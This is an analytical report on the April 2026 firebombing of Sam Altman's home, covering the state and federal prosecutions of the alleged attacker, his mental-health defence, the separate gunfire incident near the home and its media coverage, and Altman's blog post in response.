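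The writings also don't show when he decided to act. Trevisan alleged weeks of planning at the bail hearing, according to Courthouse News, which would mean Moreno-Gama began preparing no later than March. If he meant what he said in the interview, he decided after late January, but he could have decided in December or earlier if he was hiding his intentions from Longview. An exact date for "A Eulogy for Man" would narrow this down only slightly, since people can write about martyrdom without planning anything.

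Ward, Moreno-Gama's public defender, says he was suffering from acute psychosis on the night of the attack, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Longview's host thought him "earnest" and "cogent", but that was in January, more than two months earlier.

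## The state and federal prosecutions

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions over the events of 10 April. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's District Attorney, charged him under California law, and Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for the Northern District of California, charged him under federal law. The constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence does not prevent this, because the Supreme Court treats a state and the federal government as separate sovereigns, each with its own laws. It confirmed that rule in *Gamble v. United States* (2019).

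The state case is more serious than the federal one and harder to prove. Jenkins has to show that Moreno-Gama intended to kill, whereas federal prosecutors only have to show that he tried to burn certain kinds of property and possessed an illegal weapon. There is no general federal law against murder, and Altman is not one of the officials Congress has specially protected. That probably explains why Missakian did not also charge attempted murder.

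| | State case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court | US District Court, Northern District of California |
| Main charges | Attempted murder (two counts); igniting a destructive device with intent to murder | Attempted destruction of property by fire or explosives, 18 U.S.C. 844(i) |
| Other charges | Arson of a gate, attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and possession offences | Possession of an unregistered destructive device, 26 U.S.C. 5861(d) |
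| What prosecutors must prove | For the main charges, that he intended to kill | That he maliciously tried to burn property used in commerce; that he knowingly had the device and had not registered it |
| Penalties | 19 years to life | 5 to 20 years for the attempted destruction; up to 10 years for the device |

The San Francisco District Attorney listed eleven state charges, eight relating to the house and three to OpenAI's headquarters. In California, attempted murder carries five, seven or nine years, or life with the possibility of parole if the jury finds it was premeditated. Igniting a destructive device with intent to murder also carries life with the possibility of parole. Arson of a gate carries at most three years. Newsday (2026) gave the overall sentencing range as 19 years to life.

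Moreno-Gama's state public defender, Diamond Ward, therefore has a strong reason to focus on the murder-related charges. She called the case "a property crime at best" after the first state hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also accused prosecutors of inflating vandalism into a possible life sentence to please a billionaire. Jenkins replied that she would treat an attempt to murder "any average San Franciscan" the same way.

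### Proving an intent to kill

Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill and a direct step towards doing so. Murder is in one respect easier to prove, because a person who knowingly endangers life and causes a death can be guilty without having wanted anyone to die. Nobody was hurt in the attack, so prosecutors have to prove that Moreno-Gama intended to kill. They could have relied on his disregard for an obvious danger if the fire had spread and killed someone.

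Throwing a lit firebomb at a house at night would easily count as a direct step. If the thrower meant to kill, it is attempted murder even if the bottle only hits a gate, just as it is when someone shoots at a person and misses. Officials had not said by early May whether Altman was in the house, according to Newsday. This matters little, because Moreno-Gama could be guilty if he believed Altman was inside, even if Altman was away.

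The main evidence of intent is the document, which contains a statement about killing Altman and a letter in case he survived. The hour of the attack is also consistent with intent. ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reported that Jenkins alleged a premeditated plot. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) quoted her calling the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life".

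The defence's best argument is probably the way the attack was carried out. The person in the footage threw one bottle at the outside of the property and ran. He does not appear to have climbed the gate or tried a door, and police later found Moreno-Gama carrying more incendiary devices, unused. A jury might conclude that someone who had written about killing Altman lost his nerve at the house, or settled for frightening him.

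The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, has also suggested that the defendant meant to drive the people out of the house and kill them as they left. That theory is weaker because the man in the footage fled immediately instead of waiting nearby.

Based on what is public, the written evidence of intent looks strong enough to get the charge concerning Altman to trial. A conviction is less certain, because a jury would have to be sure that the defendant still intended to kill when he threw the bottle.

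### The count concerning the guard

Prosecutors need separate proof that Moreno-Gama intended to kill the security guard, even if they prove he intended to kill Altman. In a murder case, California law can transfer intent, so someone who shoots at one person, trying to kill them, and kills another is still guilty of murder. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Bland* (2002) that this rule does not apply to attempted murder.

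*Bland* still allows prosecutors to use the "kill zone" theory. Someone who puts a bomb on an airliner to kill one passenger also intends to kill the others, because their deaths are part of the method. In *People v. Canizales* (2019), the court restricted the theory, holding that it is not enough for an attacker to know that bystanders might die. A jury must find that the only reasonable inference is that the attacker meant to kill everyone in an area to make sure of killing the main target, and that the other victim was in that area.

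Burning down a house to kill one sleeping person could meet that test. A single bottle that hit a driveway gate is a much weaker case, because the fire did not reach the house and a jury could reasonably find an intent to kill only Altman, or nobody. The case is weaker still if the guard was watching from outside the house, because the guard may then not have been in the place the attacker was allegedly trying to burn.

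The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that Moreno-Gama meant to murder Altman "and anyone in the house at the time". If prosecutors can prove that, they do not need to infer his intent from the size of the fire. In *People v. Stone* (2009), the California Supreme Court accepted that a person can commit attempted murder without having a particular victim in mind, so Moreno-Gama need not have known who the guard was.

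The count concerning the guard is the weaker of the two, since the document's statement about killing concerns only Altman. The most useful evidence for it may be the recollection of guards at OpenAI's headquarters that the defendant said he had come to kill anyone inside. He allegedly said this more than an hour after the attack and about a different building, but it suggests that he was willing to kill people who merely happened to be there.

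### Does the federal arson charge cover a private home?

The more serious federal charge is under 18 U.S.C. 844(i), which applies to anyone who "maliciously" damages or destroys property by fire or explosives, or attempts to. "Maliciously" means deliberately or with conscious disregard of the likely damage, so prosecutors do not have to prove an intent to kill. The property must also be "used in" interstate or foreign commerce, or in an activity that affects it, because Congress has no general power to punish arson and relied on its power over commerce to pass this law.

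The Supreme Court considered what those words mean for a home in *Jones v. United States* (2000). Dewey Jones had thrown a Molotov cocktail into his cousin's house in Fort Wayne, Indiana. The fire badly damaged the house but hurt nobody. Federal prosecutors argued that the house was used in interstate commerce because it had a mortgage from a lender in Oklahoma, insurance from a company in Wisconsin, and gas from outside Indiana. All nine justices rejected this argument, under which the law would have covered almost every building in the country. They held that the law does not cover an owner-occupied private home that isn't used for any commercial purpose.

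Altman's case is similar. His wealth does not make his home commercial, nor does the fact that the attacker apparently chose it because of his job. However, the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Russell v. United States* (1985) that the law covers rented property, and since *Jones* some appeals courts have upheld convictions where the owner ran a business from the house. Altman owns both of the neighbouring houses at the scene. If he rented one out, or used it as a regular office, prosecutors could argue that the law covered it.

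Federal prosecutors do not seem to be relying on the fire at Altman's home for the single count. In the affidavit, FBI agent Villalobos wrote that Altman's company "operates in interstate and foreign commerce" but did not say the same of the houses. The count is also for an attempt, although the fire damaged the gate. Prosecutors allege an attempt at OpenAI's offices, which are plainly commercial.

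The charge therefore probably rests on what Moreno-Gama did at the headquarters. He did not start a fire there, so prosecutors would have to show that he intended to and took a substantial step towards it. The footage from the headquarters is good evidence of such a step, and the guards' account of his threat is evidence of his intent. The law of attempt does not require him to have poured or lit anything, though the defence could argue that he had done neither. Federal prosecutors could still use the fire at the house as evidence that he meant his threat.

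The charge of possessing an unregistered firearm, under 26 U.S.C. 5861(d), avoids the problem in *Jones*. Congress based the registration system on its power to tax, so it does not matter whether the device was near a home or an office. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew he had an incendiary bomb. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades, that they need not show he knew he had to register it. The charge is the simplest of the serious ones to prove because it requires neither intent to kill nor use of the device.

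### Would it count as domestic terrorism?

In a statement that the U.S. Department of Justice published with the charges on 13 April, Missakian said that his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama carried them out "to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials". He also said that day that the investigation was only beginning. KPRC's *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026) and Bloomberg Government omitted the condition and reported that the authorities were already treating the attack as domestic terrorism. Officials may have spoken more loosely at the press conference KPRC was covering, but the written statement is the better guide to the prosecutors' position.

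Federal law defines "domestic terrorism" but does not make it a separate crime. The definition covers crimes dangerous to human life, committed mainly in the United States, that appear intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect the government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. The FBI uses the definition in deciding how to investigate, but prosecutors must charge another offence, as they have here.

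Treating the attack as terrorism would matter mostly at sentencing. Federal judges start from advisory guidelines, which include a large increase for terrorism. For someone with no criminal record, the guideline range for a fire that knowingly endangers life starts at a little over four years, which the mandatory minimum for 844(i) would raise to five. The terrorism increase would raise the bottom of the range to 27 years. The arson charge carries at most 20 years, but the judge could order the sentence for the unregistered device to be served afterward. If the judge found that Moreno-Gama had tried to commit murder, the range could start above ten years even without the terrorism increase.

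However, the sentencing rule is narrower than the general definition. It applies to certain listed crimes, including 844(i), only if the defendant meant to influence or affect the conduct of government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against government conduct. Frightening private citizens is not enough, though a judge could consider it when choosing the sentence.

This could be a serious problem for prosecutors. The people named in the document were apparently executives, board members and investors, and the U.S. Department of Justice says that Moreno-Gama also asked others to join his movement. These details suggest that he wanted to frighten an industry into stopping, or to start a campaign against it, but none of the published passages makes a demand of the government. He may have made one in the rest of the document or in messages investigators have not released. On the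 public evidence, there is a reasonable case that the attack fits the general definition, because it may have been meant to intimidate civilians, but the case for the sentencing increase is weaker.

An earlier Bay Area case shows how much the terrorism increase can matter. In 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Casey Goonan over a series of arson attacks, including the burning of a police vehicle at the University of California, Berkeley, during the protests over the war in Gaza. KQED reported that the charges were two counts of arson and one of possessing an unregistered firearm. Goonan pleaded guilty to one count, and in September 2025 a judge applied the increase and sentenced Goonan to almost 20 years in prison. But Goonan had attacked a public university's police force, so the link to government was much easier to establish than it would be for OpenAI.

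### What the defence says about his mental health

Moreno-Gama's parents said in a statement through the public defender's office that he had recently been suffering from "a mental illness crisis" and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. According to Bloomberg Government, Ward told reporters on 14 April that Moreno-Gama had a history of autism and mental illness.

She gave more detail at the bail hearing in May, saying he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis, Courthouse News reported. In July she said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court also heard that he had a diagnosis qualifying him for mental-health diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco.

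The visits to a psychiatrist are the most important part of this account. If they began in February, he was seeking help at least five weeks before he faced any criminal charges, so his lawyers cannot have invented the problem after his arrest. Appointment records should also be easy to check. The claim that he was acutely psychotic on the night of the attack is weaker so far, because it comes from his lawyer and the public has not seen the medical evidence for it.

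Trevisan complained at the bail hearing that most of the doctor's report prosecutors received was blacked out, and she called the defence's approach "misleading". Ward answered that she had handed over what she intended to use and did not have to provide more until 30 days before trial. Disputes like this over disclosure are ordinary, and a defendant is entitled to keep some medical information private at that stage. As a result, though, neither side's public description of his health has been tested much.

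California's diversion law covers nearly every disorder in the standard American psychiatric manual, including depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, so the "qualifying" diagnosis that the court heard about in July does not confirm psychosis. None of the reports names the diagnosis.

Jenkins at first rejected the whole account. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported at the start of May that she saw no evidence of mental illness, only "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be" and worked diligently to carry it out. Judge Kenneth Wine said at the bail hearing that he had to protect the public, though Moreno-Gama might well be seriously mentally ill.

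### How mental illness could affect the state case

Mental illness can affect a prosecution at several stages, with very different tests. Competence to stand trial depends on the defendant's current condition. A court cannot try someone whose mental disorder leaves him unable to understand the proceedings or help his lawyer. When a California judge has a genuine doubt about a defendant's competence, the criminal case stops while experts examine him. That appears to have happened in a southern California murder case in June. *Criminal proceedings paused in 'Trump House' murder case* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) reported that the court had suspended proceedings while the authorities determined the defendant's mental state. If doctors restore a defendant's competence, the prosecution resumes.

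Wine granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation on 5 May. The judge still heard bail arguments a week later, and the court kept setting dates for a preliminary hearing. So the court probably had no formal doubt about Moreno-Gama's competence, and the evaluation may have been for diversion instead.

An insanity defense concerns the defendant's mental state at the time of the crime. In California, defendants must prove that a mental disorder more likely than not left them unable to understand what they were doing, or unable to tell right from wrong. Those who succeed usually go to a state hospital, possibly for many years. Federal law has a similar test, but the disorder must be severe and the defendant must prove insanity by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard.

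For an insanity defence, California courts ask whether the defendant could understand that society considers the act wrong. Someone who understood this but believed that a killing would save humanity would not meet that test. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he was going to urge others to "kill and commit crimes". The word "crimes" suggests that he knew how the law and other people would regard the attack. That weakens an insanity defence but doesn't quite rule it out, since someone with a delusion might know that an act is illegal and still be unable to see it as morally wrong. Ward entered a plea of not guilty on 5 May, and no report of the hearings mentions a plea of not guilty by reason of insanity.

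A third possible defence is that he never formed the intent to kill, or did not premeditate. California abolished the old defence of "diminished capacity", under which a defendant could argue that he was unable to form an intent. It still allows evidence of mental disorder to show that he did not form one, although an expert may not tell the jury whether he had the required intent. If this defence succeeded, the charges that require an intent to kill could fail, but the charge of arson of the gate would probably survive, leaving something close to the property crime that Ward describes. If the jury rejected only premeditation, he would still be guilty of attempted murder, but that charge would no longer carry a life sentence.

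Psychosis does not automatically help with this argument either. A man who kills his neighbour because of a delusion that the neighbour is poisoning him still intends the death. Ward would need evidence that Moreno-Gama was too confused to have a settled purpose, or that he meant the fire to do something else. She has said that his actions came from a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to Newsday.

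### Mental-health diversion

In diversion, a judge suspends the prosecution before trial so that the defendant can get treatment, for up to two years in a felony case. Diversion is not a defence and does not depend on whether the defendant is guilty. The judge dismisses the charges if the defendant does well enough, but the prosecution can resume if he does not or if he commits a new crime.

Section 1001.36 of California's Penal Code governs mental health diversion. It excludes defendants charged with murder, voluntary manslaughter, rape, some other sexual offences, or the use of weapons of mass destruction, a category that does not include an ordinary firebomb. It does not exclude attempted murder, and in 2024 a court granted diversion to a Bay Area man charged with that offence for allegedly driving his family off a cliff. ABC7 San Francisco reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed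 the attempted murder charges against him.

A defendant first needs a diagnosis. Since 2023, judges have had to presume that the disorder was a significant factor in the alleged crime unless there is clear and convincing evidence that it was not. The judge must then decide whether the defendant is suitable. A mental health expert must think that the symptoms would respond to treatment, the defendant must agree to the treatment, and the judge must be satisfied that he would not pose an unreasonable risk of committing certain very serious crimes, including murder and attempted murder. Even then, the judge has some discretion to refuse. The legislature has amended the law repeatedly and in 2025 considered bills to restrict it, so the rules could be stricter by the time a judge decides on any request from Moreno-Gama.

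The danger test would probably be his biggest obstacle. The document allegedly contains a list of other people and a call to kill, and Wine has already found him a danger to the public. Bail and diversion raise different questions, because treatment might reduce a risk that would remain if he simply went home. But a judge who had seen the list would want strong evidence that the treatment was working. Diversion would not end the federal case, in which the charge under 844(i) carries a mandatory minimum of five years.

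### Can planning and psychosis both be true?

There are substantial signs that the attack was planned rather than carried out in a moment of panic. Trevisan alleged weeks of preparation, and Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, said the attack was "not spontaneous", OPB reported. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote the document beforehand and went to two places connected with Altman.

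Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations, and it does not always look like panic. Some people in that state cannot organise a meal, but others can drive, book rooms and keep a plan secret, because the illness has changed what they believe while leaving much of their practical ability intact. They may plan more carefully because the delusion makes the task seem urgent. Jenkins's description of a man diligently pursuing a mission would fit either a mentally healthy fanatic or someone who was seriously ill.

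The planning supports premeditation and makes it hard to claim that he did not understand what he was doing. It is much weaker evidence about whether he was ill or whether illness contributed to his decision, which are the questions that matter for diversion.

His belief that AI could cause human extinction does not show that he was psychotic. Prominent scientists take the possibility seriously, and thousands of people who agree with them have never attacked anyone. Ward has not presented the belief as a symptom. In May she said that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures to address the danger of AI", which treats the danger as real. A psychiatrist would look for other symptoms, such as hearing voices or being convinced that he had been personally chosen to act. The letter's reference to a sign "from the divine" might be such a symptom, but he came from a churchgoing family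 and it could be ordinary religious language.

Timing is the weakest part of the defence account so far. Psychosis that began only on the night of 10 April cannot explain Moreno-Gama's journey from Texas or his weeks of preparation, but it could if he was already psychotic when he saw the psychiatrist in February. First episodes often occur in early adulthood and can last for weeks or months. The psychiatrist's notes from February and March should therefore be more informative than anything a doctor wrote after the arrest, when Moreno-Gama was in jail and facing a possible life sentence.

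Based on the public evidence, the defendant most likely planned the attack and was also mentally unwell. Nothing published so far establishes whether his illness was severe enough to reduce his guilt.

### From the first hearing to July

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April. At the defence's request, Judge Wine postponed for three weeks the arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges. Wine kept him in jail and issued a protective order that would bar him from approaching or contacting Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he were released.

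He first appeared in federal court on 1 May, before Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson. His federal public defender, Jodi Linker, did not ask for his release, since the state was already holding him, but reserved the right to do so later. Hixson placed him in the custody of the US Marshals and scheduled a federal preliminary hearing for 12 May.

Ward entered not-guilty pleas to the state charges for Moreno-Gama on 5 May. A week later she asked Wine to release him without bail or set bail at $10,000. She cited his clean record, his mother's move to support him during the case and offers of help from churches. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether the court would treat him the same way if the alleged victim were an ordinary member of the public. Trevisan called the suggestion of favouritism "offensive and untrue". Wine refused bail, saying it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's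 house, "no matter how incompetently".

On 11 June Maxwell reported that the defence was seeking mental-health diversion. On 8 July the court heard about the qualifying diagnosis, but Ward told reporters afterwards that the defence was not pursuing diversion "at this time".

In the remarks that ABC7 San Francisco reported, she did not explain the change. She may have wanted to avoid revealing more of his medical history, as a request would have required, while the federal case was still open. She may also have wanted to challenge the attempted murder charges first, because a judge would be more willing to grant diversion to a man accused only of burning a gate. She predicted that the District Attorney's "false narrative" would come to light, perhaps at the preliminary hearing. The decision is not final, since a defendant can generally ask for diversion until the trial begins.

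The preliminary hearing was due on 15 May, but the court eventually set it for 19 August after Moreno-Gama agreed to more time. At this hearing, prosecutors need only enough evidence to give a reasonable person a strong suspicion that he committed the crimes, not proof of guilt, so arguments about intent can fail there and still succeed at trial. Rashid, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Court Watch*, described a San Francisco hearing at which the defence argued that a killing was not malicious and should count as manslaughter, but the judge let the murder charge go ahead. At this stage, Ward would have the best chance of defeating the count concerning the guard.

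Federal prosecutors need an indictment, a formal charge approved by a grand jury, to take a felony case to trial, unless the defendant gives up that right. They normally have 30 days from an arrest on federal charges to obtain one, though a judge can allow longer. They obtained Goonan's in a few weeks. No indictment of Moreno-Gama had been reported by 8 July, more than two months after his first federal appearance, so the lawyers had probably agreed to a delay.

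Both sides may have reasons to let the state case go first. In California, a conviction or acquittal by another government for the same act is a defence, so a quick federal verdict could complicate some of Jenkins's charges. The effect might be small if the federal arson charge concerns only the headquarters, because the attempted murder charges concern the house.

The latest information on both cases dates from 8 July 2026. Moreno-Gama was then in custody, had pleaded not guilty in the state case and had not been convicted of anything. It is not clear whether the preliminary hearing took place on 19 August or, if it did, which charges went forward.

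## The gunfire near Altman's home on 12 April

Two days after the firebombing, when Moreno-Gama was already in jail, someone in a car apparently fired a gun beside Altman's property. Police arrested two people the same day. The public evidence doesn't establish that the shot was aimed at Altman's home or was related to AI, but many news outlets reported it as a second attack on Altman, and some treated it as part of a pattern of violence against AI.

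### What police and the first reports described

The San Francisco Police Department gave its official account in a short press release at 4:30 that afternoon. Officers went to Russian Hill at about 2:56 a.m. because of "possible shots fired". They learned that a car with two people in it had driven past "a residence" around the time of the possible shooting. The department's Special Investigation Division took over and identified the car's owner. Officers then detained the owner and a second person, both in their twenties, at another address. They searched the home there under a warrant, seized three guns and booked both people into the county jail for negligent discharge of a firearm.

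Police did not name Altman in the release, suggest a motive or report that a bullet had hit anything. They also did not say whether any of the three guns had fired the shot, or whether the owners held them legally.

Most of the other details come from the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet that described the initial police report. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Chief's Home Shot at With Second Attack in Days* summarised the Standard's story, reporting that a Honda Civic drove past Altman's home and returned a few minutes later. Fox News (2026) added that the car stopped near the property at 1:40 a.m. and someone fired from the passenger window. Security staff heard a gunshot before the car sped away, and a camera recorded its number plate.

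The most suspicious detail is that the car passed the house and came back, which may mean the driver was looking for it. The driver could also have been lost or looking for parking. SFist reported that police arrested the pair nearby, and if either of them lived in the area, they had an ordinary reason to drive through it.

The direction of the shot also matters, and summaries of the Standard's story differ on it. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* (2026) reported that the passenger appeared to fire "at" one side of the property, which describes a target. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reported that the passenger appeared to fire "on" that side, wording that gives only a location and would fit a shot into the air.

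All of these accounts describe a single shot, so presumably only one of the two people fired. Police still booked both for the same offence, perhaps because they did not yet know who was in the passenger seat or because they thought the driver had helped.

### The gap between 1:40 and 2:56 a.m.

The two times refer to different events. The Standard reported that the car stopped and the passenger fired at 1:40, while the police said officers responded at 2:56. The Next Web confused them, reporting that officers responded to gunfire at around 1:40. Some reports of the firebombing had similarly confused the time of the throw with that of the police response.

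Police said the first reports of possible shots came in shortly before 3 a.m., according to CBS News' *2 arrested after shots fired in San Francisco's Russian Hill neighborhood*. If the shot was fired at 1:40, more than an hour passed before anyone told them, so slow policing does not seem to explain the gap.

That is a surprising delay for guards whose employer's home had been firebombed two nights earlier. They may have been unsure that the noise was a gunshot and checked the cameras before calling. This would fit the cautious wording of the police release, and it would mean the guards already had the number plate when officers arrived. The 1:40 time may also be wrong, because of a badly set camera clock or an error in the initial report. The release gives no time for the shot, so the 1:40 time can't be checked against it.

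### What "negligent discharge" means

Section 246.3 of California's Penal Code applies to a person who fires a gun on purpose, in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill someone, even if they did not want to hurt anybody. Despite the offence's name, it does not cover accidents, such as a gun going off while someone is cleaning it. The legislature passed the law largely to deter people from firing into the air during celebrations, because the falling bullets can hit someone.

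Prosecutors can charge negligent discharge as a misdemeanour, with up to a year in county jail, or as a felony, with up to three years in custody.

Shooting at an inhabited house is a separate and more serious crime under section 246. The shooter must act maliciously as well as deliberately, and the usual prison term is three, five or seven years. A house counts as inhabited if someone lives there, even if they are out, so it would not matter whether Altman was at home. A California appeals court held in *People v. Overman* (2005) that the bullet does not have to hit a protected target. Firing close to it is enough if the shooter shows conscious indifference to the likelihood of hitting it or the people around it.

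Police could therefore have arrested the pair under section 246 without finding a bullet hole, if they had good evidence that the passenger fired towards the house. The San Francisco Police Department has used that section in an unrelated case, when it booked a man for both shooting at an inhabited dwelling and negligent discharge. California also has an offence of maliciously firing a gun from a vehicle, which seems to fit a drive-by attack well, but police did not list it in April.

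The choice of offence suggests that investigators could not show, on the first day, that anyone had aimed at the house. Their view carries some weight because they had good reason to look for a connection to the firebombing. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, reported that, according to OpenAI, the department's special investigations unit was also helping to lead the inquiry into that attack.

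However, the booking does not prove that the shot was aimless. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Ramirez* (2009) that negligent discharge is a lesser included offence of shooting at an inhabited house, so anyone who commits the more serious offence also commits negligent discharge. Police may have suspected a more serious crime and listed only what they could support within a few hours. Prosecutors can file different charges later.

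### How the story became a "second attack"

Some local coverage stayed close to the police account and would have given readers no reason to connect the arrests with AI. CBS News did not mention Altman, and KTVU's headline, *2 arrested in SF after reported gunfire in Russian Hill*, gave only the neighbourhood.

The Standard made that connection by identifying the property, which was useful because a gunshot beside a house firebombed two days earlier is newsworthy whatever its cause. Other outlets went further. The Daily Beast described the home as "shot at" in its headline, and the Washington Examiner presented a shot near the home as an alleged attempt to target it in *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack*. Police did not allege targeting in their release, and the offence for which they booked the pair does not include such an allegation.

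Shapiro's report for ABC News made the strongest physical claim, that gunfire had "struck" Altman's residence, and attributed it to police. This is probably a mistake. The police release doesn't say that any shots hit the house, and Shapiro described no damage. An officer might have told ABC more than the department published, but a bullet strike would have been important evidence of where the shooter aimed, and it would be odd for police to leave it out and still describe the shots as only "possible". Shapiro also wrote that it was unclear whether the suspects had deliberately targeted the home, but the headline left this out.

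Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) also gave a motive for the gunfire. There was already good evidence that opposition to AI lay behind the firebombing, but the article offered none for the gunfire. It reported only the car, the shot, the arrests and the guns. The headline writer seems to have assumed that two incidents at one address within days of each other must have had the same cause.

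On the morning of Monday 13 April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident was unrelated and had no connection to Altman, and that there was no indication that anyone was targeting the home. The second statement is easier to accept, because OpenAI could know whether its own security staff or the police had found signs of targeting. It is less clear how the company could have ruled out any connection about a day after the arrests, unless investigators had told it something they had not made public.

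OpenAI had reasons to play the incident down. It would have wanted to calm its employees and avoid encouraging imitators, and its first message to staff about the firebombing had made that attack sound milder than later accounts did. But Altman had just called publicly for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and a second attack would have strengthened his appeal, so a company looking for sympathy would have had little reason to deny one. The denial is consistent with what police did and deserves considerable weight, though it isn't independent proof.

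OpenAI's denial had limited effect on the coverage. Engadget updated its article early on 14 April with new information about Moreno-Gama, but kept the headline about people shooting at the house and did not add the denial. Later that day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, that the home "was attacked twice in three days". The article acknowledged that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. It still said that the attacks on him showed "an escalating pattern of violence", although there was only one attack on him in that pattern if the gunfire was unrelated.

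The Next Web was more careful. Its headline placed the gunfire "near" the home, and its article included OpenAI's denial and noted that police had not said whether the shot was aimed at the property. Even so, the article ended by listing a critical investigation of Altman, a firebombing, a plea for calm and then gunfire, "all within 72 hours". The order is right, but the events took about six days, since the New Yorker had published the investigation on 6 April, according to SFist. Readers could also take such a list to mean that each event led to the next.

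Gizchina's *Two Attacks Near Sam Altman's Home in 48 Hours* (2026) directly challenged the "second targeted attack" story, although its headline still counted two attacks. The small technology site pointed out that police had not named Altman and that most coverage had underplayed OpenAI's denial. It had no special access to the case and compared the popular version with statements available to every newsroom.

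Meanwhile, people had begun to speak of "attacks" in the plural. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a Washington Post story about violence over AI, did not mention the gunfire, but it quoted Agustín Covarrubias condemning "the attacks on Sam Altman's home". Covarrubias is a co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. Covarrubias had no reason to exaggerate violence by people who fear AI, and may just have been repeating that weekend's news reports.

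### Whether prosecutors filed charges

Fox News, Engadget and Gizchina wrote that the two people had been "charged" with negligent discharge. They were apparently describing the booking, when police record the offence for which someone was arrested. Police Chief Derrick Lew promised in the release that people who commit such acts would be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law", but in San Francisco the District Attorney's office, not the police, decides whether to take a case to court.

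It is unclear whether prosecutors charged either person, and no motive has become public. The Next Web reported on 13 April that both were still in custody. Mission Local (2026) reported in an article about an unrelated shooting that the authorities must charge and arraign a jailed suspect within 48 hours or release them. The state's deadline excludes Sundays, and 12 April was a Sunday, so prosecutors probably had until 14 or 15 April.

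Releasing the pair at that point would not necessarily mean that police had arrested the wrong people. In the case Mission Local covered, the suspect went free while the investigation continued, and a police source thought officers had made the arrest hoping to find more evidence afterwards. Prosecutors in the Russian Hill case might have wanted to compare the three guns with a bullet or casing, if police found one. They generally have three years to file a felony charge of negligent discharge. They may instead have dropped the case or settled it as a misdemeanour without attracting attention.

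The police release was still online in late November 2026, with its original request for information and no update. The lack of an update is weak evidence about the outcome, because the department may not revise old releases when a case ends.

### Does it count as anti-AI violence?

An incident counts as anti-AI violence only if evidence shows that opposition to AI or data centres was a motive. The shot on 12 April does not meet that standard, because police have published no document, online post or remark in which either person mentioned AI, OpenAI or Altman. By contrast, after someone fired at an Indianapolis councilman's home earlier that month, he reported finding a note under his doormat that read "No data centers".

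The location and timing of the shot are the only evidence of a link to AI. They are a good reason to investigate, since news of the firebombing could have inspired an imitator and the car reportedly came back before the shot. But the shot could also have been the result of drunkenness, showing off or a quarrel with someone else. Even if the passenger aimed at Altman's home, the motive might have been a personal grievance or a wish for attention.

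New evidence could change this assessment. A charge of shooting at an inhabited house would suggest that prosecutors thought the home was a target, and messages about Altman or AI on the suspects' phones might reveal a motive. Until such evidence emerges, researchers who count attacks on the AI industry should leave this incident out or list it separately as unexplained gunfire.

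## Altman's blog post and the New Yorker profile

On the afternoon of 10 April, about a day and a half before the gunfire, Altman published a long personal post on his blog. He had written it early that morning and "wasn't sure" he would publish it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home*. In the post, he suggested that a critical article had put him in danger. He was referring to a New Yorker profile from earlier that week about whether people could trust him. Journalists quickly objected. Evidence that has since emerged about Moreno-Gama's movements and writings strongly suggests that the profile did not cause the attack.

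### The post of 10 April

Altman opened the post with a photograph of his husband and their young son. He wrote that the family normally tried to stay private, but he hoped the picture might "dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house", whatever that person thought of him. He presumably thought people would find it harder to attack a home once they had seen who lived there, though the picture also made his family easier to recognise. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted the post at length.

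Altman wrote that the bottle had "bounced off the house". The fire was on the driveway gate, so he was probably using "house" loosely or repeating what he had heard in the first few hours.

"Words have power too," Altman wrote, referring to an "incendiary article" from a few days before without naming the magazine. On 9 April, the day before the attack, someone had told him that its publication at a time of such anxiety about AI put him in more danger. He had "brushed it aside". Now he was awake in the middle of the night, angry, and thinking that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". In the published extracts he never says outright that the article caused the attack, but he described a warning that seemed to have come true within a day, and many readers inferred a link.

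Altman then turned to his beliefs about AI, calling it a "moral obligation" to work towards prosperity and advance science. He predicted that demand for AI would be almost unlimited and wrote that the world "deserves huge amounts of AI". He called fear and anxiety about AI "justified" because society was going through its largest change in a long time, and perhaps ever. The Decoder reported that he wanted a "society-wide response" to the dangers, including new policies to help people through a "difficult economic transition".

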